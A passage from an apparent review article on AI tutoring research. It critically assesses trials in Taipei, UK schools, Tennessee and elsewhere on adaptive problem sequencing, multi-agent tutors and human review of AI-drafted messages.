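Most of the systems that estimated the learner's state did use the estimate, but this can mean little more than adding it to a model's instructions. Adak and colleagues cite work by Borchers and Shou, who found that language models' tutoring changed only a little in response to information about students' errors and skills. Fixed rules have a clear advantage here, since in ES-LLMs the next teaching move always changes when a student's estimate crosses 0.95.

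The count of nine is approximate. Adak and colleagues record a teaching policy for ES-LLMs but no learner estimate, although Kadir's paper describes both BKT and the threshold that depends on it. They also don't record its use of simulated students, despite the 2,400 runs. They coded ambiguous cases as absent, so they may have missed other studies that connect the parts. But they rate the evidence in five of the nine as going no further than teaching quality, which suggests they interpreted "measured outcome" loosely.

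Only one of the nine studies measured learning in real people. It took place in high schools in Taipei and used a tutor whose learner model draws on more than whether answers are right or wrong.

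## Choosing each student's next problem in Taipei high schools

The tutor used in Taipei adapts only the difficulty of the next practice problem to each student. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with the city government in a five-month Python course at ten high schools. Students watched recorded lectures, solved problems on a website and could ask a chatbot for help. An algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for half of the students, and the other half followed a fixed order from easy to hard.

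This system is only loosely a team of agents. Students talk to a single chatbot, and a separate algorithm that doesn't converse picks the problems. But other language models write and repair problems and read students' work in the background, and the planning happens outside the chat, as in ES-LLMs.

### Writing and checking 500 problems

An adaptive course needs a large stock of problems because students take different routes through it. Each of the ten modules has 40 problems, ten at each of four levels (easy, medium, hard and very hard), although homework usually requires only 15. With spares, the bank holds about 500. The researchers produced them in four steps:

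1. GPT-4o reads lecture slides and earlier practice problems, then drafts a new problem with a solution and test cases.
2. A script checks that the problem, the solution and the tests are consistent.
3. If the check fails, the error message goes to a second model, Claude, which revises the draft until it passes.
4. A teaching assistant reviews and edits the result before it enters the bank.

The script can't catch an error that the model makes in both its solution and its tests. For example, one problem asks for a function that taxes incomes from $10,000 to $20,000 inclusive at 4%, and higher incomes at 5%. If the model taxed an income of exactly $20,000 at 5% in both, the script would pass them, and a person would have to notice that they contradict the question. Three teaching assistants and three members of the research team checked every problem that had passed the script, which is practical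 when the work happens once, before the course begins.

The chatbot also runs on GPT-4o, but its replies are not reviewed in this way. It receives the sample solution along with each student's question, and its instructions forbid direct answers and full code. The website also disables copying and pasting.

### Why right or wrong isn't enough

Bayesian knowledge tracing relies on right and wrong answers, which would reveal almost nothing about learning in this course. Students rarely solve a programming problem on the first try, often because of a small syntax error, and they can't move on until they have solved it. Most first attempts would therefore be recorded as wrong and all final attempts as right, regardless of how much students had learned.

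The number of attempts is more informative, but some students resubmit after every trivial edit. Chung and colleagues therefore have a language model read each student's series of submissions and count only those that change the program's logic, approach or function. For example, adding a check that an internet address has four parts counts, but adding a space after a comma doesn't. The number of these meaningful attempts explained 14% of the variation in students' learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw count.

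A language model also rates students' conversations with the chatbot. Asking what a line of code does earns a higher rating than asking for the answer. The system uses these ratings and records from earlier modules to predict whether a student will be a fast or slow learner in the next one. Given one fast and one slow learner, the prediction model ranked them correctly 72% of the time with the evidence from language models and 64% without it. In the published formulas, the chat ratings affect only this initial prediction. Once a module is under way, the estimate changes only with the number of meaningful attempts.

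### Many guesses about one student

The learner model describes a student with three numbers: where they start, the best level they would reach with plenty of practice, and how fast they get there. It measures the first two in effort, roughly the number of meaningful attempts a student needs on a standard task, so lower is better and the student's "mastery ceiling" is actually a floor. After each problem, effort moves closer to that floor:

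new effort = floor + (old effort − floor) × e^(−speed × (1.2 + level))

The level runs from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. The formula assumes that harder problems always teach more, even to a beginner. A second formula predicts how many attempts the student will need on the problem itself:

expected attempts = 0.9 × new effort × (1 + level)

The researchers designed these formulas by hand to match patterns in a pilot course the summer before.

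The system estimates a student's three numbers with a particle filter, because nobody can observe them directly. The filter keeps many candidate versions of the student, taken from the records of earlier learners, and weights each by how plausible it is. When the student finishes a problem, the filter raises the weights of candidates that predicted the number of attempts well and lowers the rest.

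An invented student, Mei, has only two candidate versions, one fast and one slow, which begin with equal weight. Both need five attempts at the start and would eventually need one, but the fast version has a speed of 0.5 and the slow version 0.1. Mei solves an easy problem in two meaningful attempts, then needs seven for a medium one.

| | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts on the easy problem | 2.9 | 4.1 |
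| Weight after Mei needs two | 63% | 37% |
| Expected attempts on the medium problem | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Weight after Mei needs seven | 22% | 78% |

The weights come from the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for how counts vary around their average. It gives the fast version a 23% chance of needing exactly two attempts on the easy problem and the slow version a 14% chance. The fast version's weight therefore becomes 23 / (23 + 14), or about 63% using the unrounded chances. The second problem reverses the estimate.

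### Planning ten problems to assign one

The system then has to turn these weights into a choice. Each candidate has a target level, which rises as the student gets closer to the floor. A problem at the target level scores 1, and the score drops by 0.25 for each level it misses by. After Mei's first problem, the target is medium for the fast version and easy for the slow one:

medium: 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 0.75 ≈ 0.91

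easy: 0.63 × 0.75 + 0.37 × 1 ≈ 0.84

A medium problem scores highest if we consider only the next problem, but the real planner considers the next ten. For each of the four levels, it simulates 50 sequences of ten problems that start at that level, then picks the starting level with the highest average total. It assigns one problem at that level, waits for the result, updates the weights and plans again. After Mei's seven attempts, the slow version has most of the weight and its target is still easy, so she would probably get an easy problem next.

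The score measures how closely the planner hits target levels. The researchers set these by judgment, based on the idea that students learn most from problems slightly beyond what they can already do. If the targets are wrong, a planner could score higher without choosing better problems for students.

Looking further ahead also made little difference in simulation. On held-out data from ten pilot students, the full system averaged 0.942 out of 1. A version that looked only one problem ahead averaged 0.931, and one whose starting estimate didn't use evidence from language models averaged 0.935. The fixed order averaged 0.578. But the simulated students were based on the researchers' formulas, so these scores are weak evidence of how much a real student would learn.

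### What the trial compared

The trial enrolled 1,047 students, all of them volunteers according to The Hechinger Report. The researchers randomised individual students, so both groups included students from the same schools. Everyone had the same lectures, problem bank and chatbot, and had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module. The course ended with a two-hour handwritten exam, taken without digital devices and marked by outside graders. Students had a reason to try, because those who passed could earn a certificate to use in university applications.

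Among the 770 students in the main analysis, the adaptive group scored 0.156 SD higher than the fixed-order group, or 0.150 SD higher after adjusting for students' backgrounds, schools and grades. The fixed-order group averaged about 32 points out of 100, and the adaptive group averaged 3.6 points more. The 95% confidence interval for the unadjusted effect runs from about 0.01 to 0.30 SD, so the benefit could be almost zero or about twice the estimate.

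Both groups had the chatbot, so the trial measured the effect of adaptive sequencing and can't show whether an AI tutor improved the course. The *Research Spotlight* from Wharton's Mack Institute, which helped fund the work, also describes the result as the effect of personalised homework.

The researchers varied the chatbot only in its teaching style, which they assigned at random: helping students discover ideas, drilling them with immediate feedback, or acting as a study companion. The style made no detectable difference to exam scores. This suggests that developers could spend less time on a chatbot's manner and more on what students practise. A chatbot's instructions may still be important, since all three versions had the same ban on direct answers.

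Beginners gained 0.215 SD from adaptive sequencing, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008 SD). A fixed order may suit beginners least because they differ most in how quickly they pick up the basics, but the difference between the two effects was not quite statistically significant (p = .066). Students at less selective schools also appeared to benefit more, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .328).

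Chung and colleagues also list about thirty earlier experiments with adaptive teaching systems, with mixed results. Many compared the system with a random order, which is easy to beat, or tested a package that included teacher training. The Taipei trial is more convincing than most of these because it changed only the order of the problems and compared it with an order that a teacher might use.

### The 277 students left out

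The main analysis leaves out more than a quarter of the students who enrolled:

| Reason for exclusion | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not take the exam | 94 |
| Flagged for cheating in the exam | 29 |
| Final-year students on an accelerated course | 154 |

The first two exclusions followed rules the researchers had registered before the analysis. Overall, the study lost 26.7% of the fixed-order group and 26.2% of the adaptive group, so there is no sign that adaptive homework led more students to leave. All the cheating cases came from one classroom, where there had been a misunderstanding about the exam instructions.

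The final-year students started early because of their graduation date, and delays in connecting the website to the government's system meant that the algorithm became active only a month into their course, about halfway through. Chung and colleagues reasonably expected little benefit for these students, but they decided to leave them out in response to problems during the study. Including them reduces the gain to 0.116 SD, which is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

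The lower figure is consistent with the higher one, because a true effect would shrink somewhat if a sixth of the sample got only half the treatment. Still, the finding depends on a defensible choice that another team might have made differently. The trial supports a small benefit, but a second trial could plausibly fail to find it.

### Engagement or harder problems

The two groups completed almost the same number of problems. The adaptive group spent more time on them, made more attempts, and had conversations with the chatbot that an AI model rated as more productive. Chung and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, and found that the extra time or attempts could account for essentially all of the gain. They conclude that adaptive sequencing worked by keeping students engaged.

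But the extra time may not reflect engagement, because the adaptive group also got harder problems on average, which take longer and need more attempts even if the student is no more interested. The researchers also didn't randomise how long students worked, and they acknowledge that something unmeasured could have affected both effort and exam scores.

The researchers try to rule out difficulty as the explanation with data from the pilot, where some students got problems at random difficulty levels. Average difficulty had no statistically significant link with exam scores among 28 students, but that sample is far too small to rule much out. The estimate was a gain of 0.42 SD per level, with a margin of error that runs from harm to a benefit of more than 1 SD. Their stronger evidence is that harder problems seemed to help mainly the pilot students who already knew Python, while beginners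 gained most in the trial.

The trial had no group with a fixed order that got harder sooner. In the simulations, the fixed order began with nine easy problems out of 15 and had an average level of 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.7 for the adaptive system. Chung and colleagues describe the adaptive group's problems in the real course as only somewhat harder, so the gap there was probably smaller. Still, some of the benefit may have come from skipping easy problems that most students didn't need, which a school could do without an algorithm by shortening the homework list.

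### Six to nine months of schooling

The researchers write that 0.15 SD equals six to nine months of additional schooling "by some estimates", and the Mack Institute repeats the claim. The calculation starts from a World Bank framework in which students in stronger school systems, such as those of Finland and the United States, gain about 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year:

0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5 years, or six months

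0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75 years, or nine months

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is poor. A few months of teaching affect scores on an exam in a new subject much more than scores on a broad test of skills that students have been building since childhood. Taken literally, the claim would mean that changing the order of homework in a five-month course added more learning than five months of school.

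A rough calculation using exam points gives a very different answer. If the fixed-order students had started from zero and earned their 32 points at a steady rate over five months, 3.6 points would equal two to three weeks of progress. Many of them already knew some Python, so they must have gained less than 32 points during the course. The true figure is therefore higher, but without a pre-test nobody can say by how much. The gain is easier to interpret as 3.6 points, or a move from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, which is still useful if it requires no extra teaching.

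### Agents that plan the whole path

The Taipei algorithm works within a course that people designed. It can't change the order of the modules or move a student to a different subject. Some teams of agents instead try to plan everything, starting from the learner's goal.

*LLM-powered Multi-agent Framework for Goal-oriented Learning in Intelligent Tutoring System* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes GenMentor, a tutoring system designed for working adults. If an accountant wants to become a data analyst, one agent, trained on job advertisements, turns that goal into a list of skills. It then compares the list with the accountant's CV and keeps the skills that are missing, perhaps databases and statistics. A second agent builds a profile of the accountant's knowledge, preferences and study habits, and updates it after each session. A third arranges the missing skills into a path, and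 a simulated student with the same profile comments on it. A fourth outlines the materials for each session, drafts them section by section and combines the drafts.

As in the fraction tutor, an early error can affect every later agent's work, for example if the CV lists a statistics course that the accountant has long forgotten. The researchers evaluated the skills, paths and materials with automated and human ratings, and studied how professional learners used the system. They report better guidance and materials that fit the learner's goal, but these benefits don't show that people learned more.

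*PersonalPlan* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans on a smaller scale. It takes a programming question and a description of the person asking, then decides which agents should help, in what order and with which tools. The researchers trained it on 2,738 plans that Claude wrote for questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and kept another 305 for testing. Further training rewarded plans that would run without errors, covered four phases of teaching, and mentioned words from the learner's profile. The last reward is a crude measure of personalisation, since a plan can mention that someone is a web developer and still teach them what it would teach anyone else.

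To test the plans, the researchers had other agents carry them out, with GPT-4o-mini playing the learner. The larger version of PersonalPlan scored 0.76 for fit to the learner's profile, while AutoAgents, a general-purpose system, scored 0.28. But with both systems, the simulated learner ended up with working code 92% of the time. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini could solve most of the problems anyway, in which case this test can't show whether personalisation helps. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their system plans and acts without live input from a learner.

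*AgentTutor* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model as the learner. The system breaks a topic into smaller goals, questions the learner, searches the web for suitable material, teaches, sets practice tasks, and records what happened for later use. After ten turns of teaching, GPT-3.5 solved 92.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, compared with 68.1% using the best alternative method.

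GPT-3.5 could already program, so this tests whether the system gives a model useful information. Most of the advantage came from its web search, and without it the score fell to 72.9%. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so a search could well turn up material very close to the answers. Three teaching experts rated AgentTutor highly, but Liu and colleagues list the lack of testing with real learners as a limitation.

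Only *Agentic University* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has before-and-after test scores from people. It divides the work into planning, mentoring, assessment and replanning. The system turns a goal into stages and topics with videos, questions, small projects and a final simulated workplace task. When a learner struggles, three agents examine the evidence separately and discuss any large disagreement. If they find a gap, the system proposes an extra lesson or exercise without changing the rest of the path.

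The researchers first used a model to compare programs for 96 simulated learners. On a 100-point scale, Agentic University scored 19 points higher than GenMentor for assessment design, but only about one point higher for personalisation, which wasn't statistically significant. They then gave 32 adults about 54 hours to study with one system or the other. People using Agentic University gained 12.2 points on a 50-point test, compared with 5.6 for people using GenMentor (p = .035).

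Part of that difference arose because the Agentic University group started almost 3 points lower. It finished 3.7 points higher, but with 16 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The researchers also didn't control how long people studied, and Agentic University offered videos and projects while GenMentor relied on text and quizzes. Both systems are teams of agents, so the study can't show that a team plans better than a single model or a human teacher. Everyone also had the same goal, to become a product manager for AI video tools, so the study didn't test the main promise of these systems, a path built around what each person wants to learn.

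Agentic University asks learners to approve each change to their path, which gives them some control and a chance to correct a wrong assumption about their background. But a beginner who has just failed a test may not know whether the proposed lesson addresses the real problem or whether its content is correct. The teaching assistants in Taipei could judge each practice problem in this way because they already knew Python.

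## Human tutors who approve what the AI drafts

In Taipei, people checked the practice problems but not the chatbot's replies, since nobody can review a conversation in advance. In the LearnLM trial mentioned earlier, in five UK secondary schools, a qualified teacher approved, edited or replaced each of the model's drafts before the student saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports the results.

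### From a wrong answer to an approved message

Eedi runs a mathematics website that the schools already used for about an hour a week. Its questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option matches a known misconception. Suppose a question asks for the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2. The answer is 8 + 8 = 16, but a student who loses a minus sign in the second term gets 8 − 8 = 0. If 0 is an option, choosing it suggests that error.

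In the trial, a wrong answer to the first question of a unit opened a chat. With LearnLM, it went like this:

1. The website sent LearnLM the question, the student's answer, the likely misconception and an explanation of the correct answer.
2. LearnLM drafted a short message. Its instructions were to ask one question at a time and never give the answer, so here it might ask what −4 times −2 is.
3. The tutor sent the draft, edited it or wrote something else.
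4. The student replied, and LearnLM drafted the next message.
5. After the chat, the student tried the same question again.

LearnLM's task was easier than that of most AI tutors, because it didn't have to solve the problem or work out where the student had gone wrong. The LearnLM Team acknowledge that the results may not carry over to subjects like history, where answers are less clear-cut.

The instructions also told LearnLM not to reveal that it was a bot. Students knew from the consent process that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same whether or not LearnLM was drafting. This instruction is defensible when a human tutor approves every message, but it would deceive students if no tutor were involved.

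The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15. The researchers randomly assigned 91 of them to written hints and 74 to tutoring. Each time a student in the tutoring group needed help, the website randomly assigned them either a tutor working alone or a tutor supervising LearnLM. The same 17 tutors did both jobs.

### What the tutors changed

Tutors sent 2,691 of the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted (74.4%) unchanged. The paper's headline figure of 76.4% also includes messages in which tutors changed only one or two characters, nearly always to remove or swap an emoji.

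Stanford's SCALE Initiative takes the approval rate as a sign that AI can be a "reliable instructional tool on its own". But a student needs a whole conversation to go well, and a typical session had about eight drafts. If each draft had an independent 74.4% chance of approval, the chance that all eight would pass is:

0.744⁸ ≈ 0.09

On that assumption, tutors would have changed something in nine out of ten sessions. Edits probably cluster in difficult sessions, so the share of untouched sessions is likely higher than one in ten, but it must still be well below three-quarters unless nearly all the edits fell in a few sessions.

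Most edits had little to do with accuracy. Tutors changed the pace in 44.3% of edits, usually to let a student move on. After a student found the right answer, LearnLM tended to keep asking why it was right, and tutors said that students got frustrated and lost interest. Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer, and 19.5% changed its tone.

After the trial, tutors reviewed the edits and found five errors but no harmful content. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, one contained a stray Chinese word, and three got details of the conversation wrong, such as which option the student had chosen.

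The LearnLM Team report this as an error rate of 0.1%, or five out of 3,617. But as they describe it, the review covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed, so it would have missed any error in a draft that a tutor approved unchanged. The five errors are the ones tutors caught, and the number they missed is unknown.

### How sure the 5.5-point lead is

The researchers measured success at three points, and adjusted the results for how well each student had done before the trial:

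| Correct answers | Written hint | Tutor alone | Tutor with LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one question in the unit after help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best evidence of learning because students answered a question on a new topic before getting any help with it. Students who had needed no help in the previous unit got 69.0% of these questions right, and those taught with LearnLM did nearly as well.

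The difference between 66.2% and 60.7% has a 95% credible interval of −1.4 to +12.4 points, meaning that, given the data and the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM's sessions were better at 93.6%, which leaves about a one in sixteen chance that they were not. The result, based on 704 answers, is promising, but the researchers overstate it when they call it "a clear advantage".

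The comparison may overstate LearnLM's benefit for two reasons. It includes only students who started the next unit on the same day, which happened after about 75% of the sessions with a tutor alone and 70% of those with LearnLM. If weaker students were more likely to stop after a LearnLM session, the score for those who continued would be misleadingly high. LearnLM sessions also took longer, averaging 5.1 minutes compared with 3.9, so students may have gained from the extra time. However, some tutors said they had picked up new ways of asking questions from LearnLM. If they used these when working alone, the trial would understate the difference.

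The much larger lead over written hints on the second try is hard to attribute to chance, but the hint results include some students who didn't want to talk to anyone. When a student cancelled a chat before it began, the website gave a hint instead, and the researchers counted it as a hint.

The trial estimates the difference between a teacher using LearnLM and a teacher working alone. No student used LearnLM without a teacher, so the trial can't show how many of the 66.2% would have succeeded if every draft had been sent without a teacher's review.

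### Suggestions that only the tutor sees

Tutor CoPilot drafts replies only when the human tutor asks for them. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested it with FEV Tutor, a company whose staff tutor children by chat. When a tutor presses a button, the system replaces names with placeholders and sends the last ten messages and the lesson topic to GPT-4, with instructions based on how experienced teachers reason about students' mistakes. The tutor then gets three possible replies, each using a different strategy, such as a hint or a simpler question, and can edit one, ask for others or ignore them all.

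The trial ran from March to May 2024 in a large school district in the southern United States. It included 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6. The students were all eligible for tutoring because they were behind in mathematics, and most came from low-income families. The researchers randomised the tutors rather than the students because the company matched students to whoever was free, so the same student could have a tutor with the tool one day and a tutor without it another.

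Each session could end with an "exit ticket", a short test that tutors couldn't help with. Students passed it in 66% of sessions where the tutor had access to the tool and 62% of sessions where the tutor didn't, a difference of 4 points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 7). An analysis that allows for differences between tutors and between students gives a similar estimate of 3.7 points.

Tutors with access used the tool in only about 29% of their sessions. If it helps only when someone presses the button, the effect in those sessions must be larger:

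4 / 0.29 ≈ 14 percentage points

Wang and colleagues get the same figure from a more careful version of this calculation. But the assumption may not quite hold, because these tutors also had extra training, and practising with the suggestions may have improved their teaching even when they didn't use the tool.

The researchers also found that tutors with the tool asked students to explain their thinking about 10% more often and gave less generic praise. Only about 3% of tutors' messages asked for an explanation to begin with, so the increase was closer to 0.3 percentage points than to the 10 the SCALE Initiative reports. Such a small shift seems unlikely to account for the whole improvement in exit tickets.

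Students of the lowest-rated third of tutors gained most, with a pass rate of 65% instead of 56%. For students of the least experienced third, it was 68% instead of 61%. Good advice plausibly helps weaker tutors most, but the trial is less conclusive on this than its summary suggests. The effect was 5.9 points larger for low-rated tutors than for high-rated ones, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so there may be no difference. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that AI support can be particularly effective for weaker tutors, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Susanna Loeb is an author of both papers.

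The trial found no significant effect on end-of-year mathematics tests. It could hardly have found one, since most students had few sessions with tutors who had the tool. Wang and colleagues estimate what a full year might do by assuming 30 sessions and using an earlier finding that each exit ticket passed goes with a test score 0.02 SD higher:

30 × 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.024 SD

This effect is tiny and may be an overestimate, because students who pass more exit tickets probably differ in other ways that raise their scores. The researchers calculate that confirming an effect this small would require about 16,000 students.

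The tool is cheap to run. Model fees for 429 tutors came to $1,419.66 over two months, or about $20 per tutor per year. That excludes the cost of building the tool and the time tutors spent on training.

Tutors liked the clear explanations but complained that some suggestions were "too smart" for the child's grade, so they had to simplify them. In an early pilot, they also had to wait more than 30 seconds for a suggestion, a long time to keep a child waiting, so the developers made the system faster before the trial.

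### Who catches an error

With both LearnLM and Tutor CoPilot, the tutor sees a bad message before the student does, but a careless tutor is less likely to send it with Tutor CoPilot. LearnLM's draft is ready to send, so approving it is easiest. Tutor CoPilot users have to ask for help and then choose one of three replies, which takes at least some thought. Having three replies may also make a poor one easier to spot, although they all come from the same model and could share a mistake.

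The reviewers differ too. Eedi's tutors were qualified teachers checking school mathematics, and most had more than ten years' experience. FEV Tutor's staff had worked for the company for about two years on average. If the weakest tutors do gain most from suggestions, the tool helps most where the human check is least reliable. A tutor who isn't sure how to explain the difference between a mean and a median may not notice when a suggestion gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues don't report how many suggestions contained errors or how many of those reached students.

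### Eleven seconds per draft

Neither study timed how long a review takes, but the LearnLM Team ran a small simulation afterwards that gives some idea. Six tutors chatted with six colleagues who played students and kept opening new conversations until the tutor couldn't cope. Working alone, tutors managed an average of 2.3 conversations at once. With LearnLM they managed 3.5, but each conversation took longer:

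tutor alone: 2.3 × 60 / 3.9 ≈ 35 sessions an hour

tutor with LearnLM: 3.5 × 60 / 5.1 ≈ 41 sessions an hour

That 16% increase would cut the estimated cost of a session from about £1.00 to £0.86, nearly all of it the tutor's pay. AI can't make tutoring much cheaper as long as someone reads every message.

At 41 sessions an hour and eight drafts per session, a tutor gets about 330 drafts an hour, or one every 11 seconds. Suppose that the tutor changes 25.6% of them, as in the trial, and that each change takes 25 seconds, which is a guess. For every 100 drafts:

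time available: 100 × 10.9 = 1,090 seconds

time spent on changes: 25.6 × 25 = 640 seconds

time left for each approval: 450 / 74.4 ≈ 6 seconds

In those six seconds, the tutor has to remember which conversation this is, read the student's message and check the draft. That is enough time to check a draft like "What is −4 times −2?" but not a subtle claim about a graph. The simulation pushed tutors to their limit, so six seconds is close to the worst case. Under the same assumptions, a tutor handling two conversations at a time has 17 seconds per approval.

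If one draft in 200 contains a factual error, the busy tutor would get 1.65 such drafts an hour. A tutor who catches 90% of them would let one through about every six hours, while one who catches half would let one through about every 73 minutes. Both would approve roughly three-quarters of all drafts, so their approval rates wouldn't show which one was checking more carefully.

A better model makes this problem worse in one respect, because it's hard to stay alert for rare errors. If LearnLM's real error rate were as low as the five errors suggest, a tutor working at this pace would meet one about every two hours. Any error the tutor misses also reaches the student with the tutor's approval. A company could test its reviewers by putting deliberately wrong drafts into practice sessions and counting how many they stop. Automated checkers, covered later, need the same test even though they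 don't get tired.

### The larger trials of 2026

Eedi began a second UK trial with Google DeepMind in spring 2026. Eedi's *Launched* reports 1,525 students at ten schools, while the registry entry, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), lists a planned sample of about 1,200. The trial has four groups: written and video material, a human tutor alone, and two groups with supervised AI. In one of the AI groups, the AI receives information only about the current question. In the other, it also receives the student's past results and misconceptions, so the trial tests whether a fuller learner model helps.

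The design fixes several weaknesses of the first trial. Each student stays in one group throughout, and the main outcome is a standardised mathematics test instead of the next question on the website. The planned sample gives a 99% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between the two AI groups, but only a 59% chance of detecting one of 0.1 SD. The human-tutor group is smaller, so comparisons with it will be less precise.

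Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but the registry entry, last updated in April, has none. The results won't show whether human review is necessary, because a tutor approves every AI message in both AI groups. A fifth group with unsupervised AI would answer that question, but schools would need good reason to think it was safe. Eedi announced in May 2026 that it is also taking part in a year-long evaluation in two US school districts.

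### What the law asks of a reviewer

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including any intended to evaluate learning outcomes, even when those outcomes are used to steer a student's learning. An algorithm like the one in Taipei would probably count as high-risk, but it is less clear whether a tool that only suggests wording to a tutor would.

The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and override their output, but it doesn't require a person to approve every message. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which is the risk for a tutor with six seconds per draft. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

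The UK government has invited companies to build AI tutors for pupils in Years 9 and 10, and up to eight of them will start testing in schools "under teacher supervision". If a class of 30 pupils all chatted at the pace of the LearnLM sessions, the AI would write about 47 messages a minute. One teacher couldn't approve them all, so supervision in an ordinary classroom would have to mean something looser, such as walking around the room or reading some of the conversations afterwards.

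## AI tutors in ordinary classes in Tennessee and Maryland

Two large trials, one in Tennessee middle schools and one at the University of Maryland, tested AI tutors as finished products. Neither compared a team of agents with a single agent, and students in both saw just one chatbot. The trials are still relevant to teams because they show what happens over months in ordinary classes, where students may use a tutor, ignore it or depend on it. In the LearnLM trial, a wrong answer opened a chat automatically. Most products wait for the student to ask for help, so using a team of agents makes no difference to students who don't ask.

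### A daily session with a tutor one click away

Khan Academy is a website with lessons and practice exercises. In 2023 it launched Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers and was originally based on GPT-4. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested the website and the tutor together in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years from 2024 to 2026.

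The students were behind in mathematics and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In classes with the program, they spent this session on Khan Academy. The site chose exercises based on each student's latest score on MAP, a standardised test that the district gives three times a year. A student who got stuck could open a chat with Khanmigo or click a suggested prompt, such as a request to check an answer.

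In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use the program, and the others continued with their usual remedial work. In 14 of the 18 schools, that work included other practice software without a chatbot. The trial therefore compares the combination of Khan Academy and Khanmigo with the mix of worksheets, small-group teaching and software that schools already used.

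Students with the program practised for about 30 minutes a week on average, although the timetable allowed more than two hours. Assemblies, test weeks, absences and cancelled sessions took up much of the remaining time. The average also includes students who had improved enough to leave the remedial class. Those still attending in the second year practised for about 45 minutes a week.

### What students typed

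For 563 students in the second year, the researchers matched every message to Khanmigo with the exercise the student was doing. Of these students, 96% wrote to the tutor at least once, but the median student did so on a third of practice days. Students made a mistake in 56,362 exercises and sent a message during 9,362 of these, or 17%.

| Kind of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
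| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Little effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The bare answers are hard to interpret. If a tutor asks for the sides of a rectangle, "10, 6" is a good reply, so more than 14.5% of the messages may have come from students who were thinking about the mathematics. But students seldom started such an exchange themselves. One asked for the answer, saying that the question was already marked wrong, so there was no point in doing it again. That student had little incentive to discuss the problem, since a conversation would take time and couldn't undo the mistake.

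In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself shortly after the page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote. The LearnLM chats began with a message about the student's own mistake, which is probably harder to ignore than an open window. After the trial, Khan Academy introduced a redesign that activates Khanmigo throughout practice.

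Even if a planning agent and a checking agent had improved everything Khanmigo wrote, students would have seen the improvement in only about one in six of the exercises where they went wrong. An agent that decides when to start a conversation might help more than one that improves the replies, though the trial didn't test this.

### A gain of 1.3 percentile ranks

Assignment to the program raised MAP scores by about 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. Over a school year the gain was 0.062 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The gain was 0.020 SD in the first year and 0.084 SD in the second, when students practised more, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = .61).

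The evidence for any gain is reasonable but not overwhelming. The estimate for both years together is significant only at the 10% level. The estimate per term is significant at the 5% level with the standard method, but just misses it (p = .051) with a method that better accounts for the small number of randomised grades. Oreopoulos and Low also registered the state mathematics test as a main outcome and will add its results when they are final. Those results will be a useful check because MAP scores determined which exercises students got, so the practice may have suited the MAP test unusually well.

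Khan Academy's founder prefers a larger number. Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, points out that his organisation didn't design or run the study, and takes 0.14 SD as the figure to remember. This is an estimate for students who attended the remedial sessions throughout the second year. On average, students assigned to the program attended for 61% of that year's terms, because many improved and left:

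0.084 / 0.61 ≈ 0.14 SD

The adjustment is legitimate, but it assumes that students stop benefiting as soon as they leave the class. If they keep some of the benefit, 0.14 SD is too high. That estimate also comes from the better of the two years, and the same calculation using both years gives 0.09 SD.

### Practice or tutor

Oreopoulos and Low doubt that Khanmigo produced the gain. They compare it with an earlier study, of which Oreopoulos was also an author, that estimated what students learn from an hour on Khan Academy without AI. The average was 0.0047 SD per hour, rising to 0.0086 SD in classes that were good at turning practice into mastered skills. Students in the Tennessee program practised for an average of 10.8 hours in the second year:

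10.8 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05 SD

10.8 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.09 SD

The measured gain of 0.084 SD lies between the two, so practice alone could account for it. Within the program, students who mastered more skills per week also had higher scores at the end of the term. So did students who chatted more, but that link disappeared once the researchers controlled for mastered skills. This second comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't randomise how much students chatted, and a helpful chat could raise scores by helping a student master a skill.

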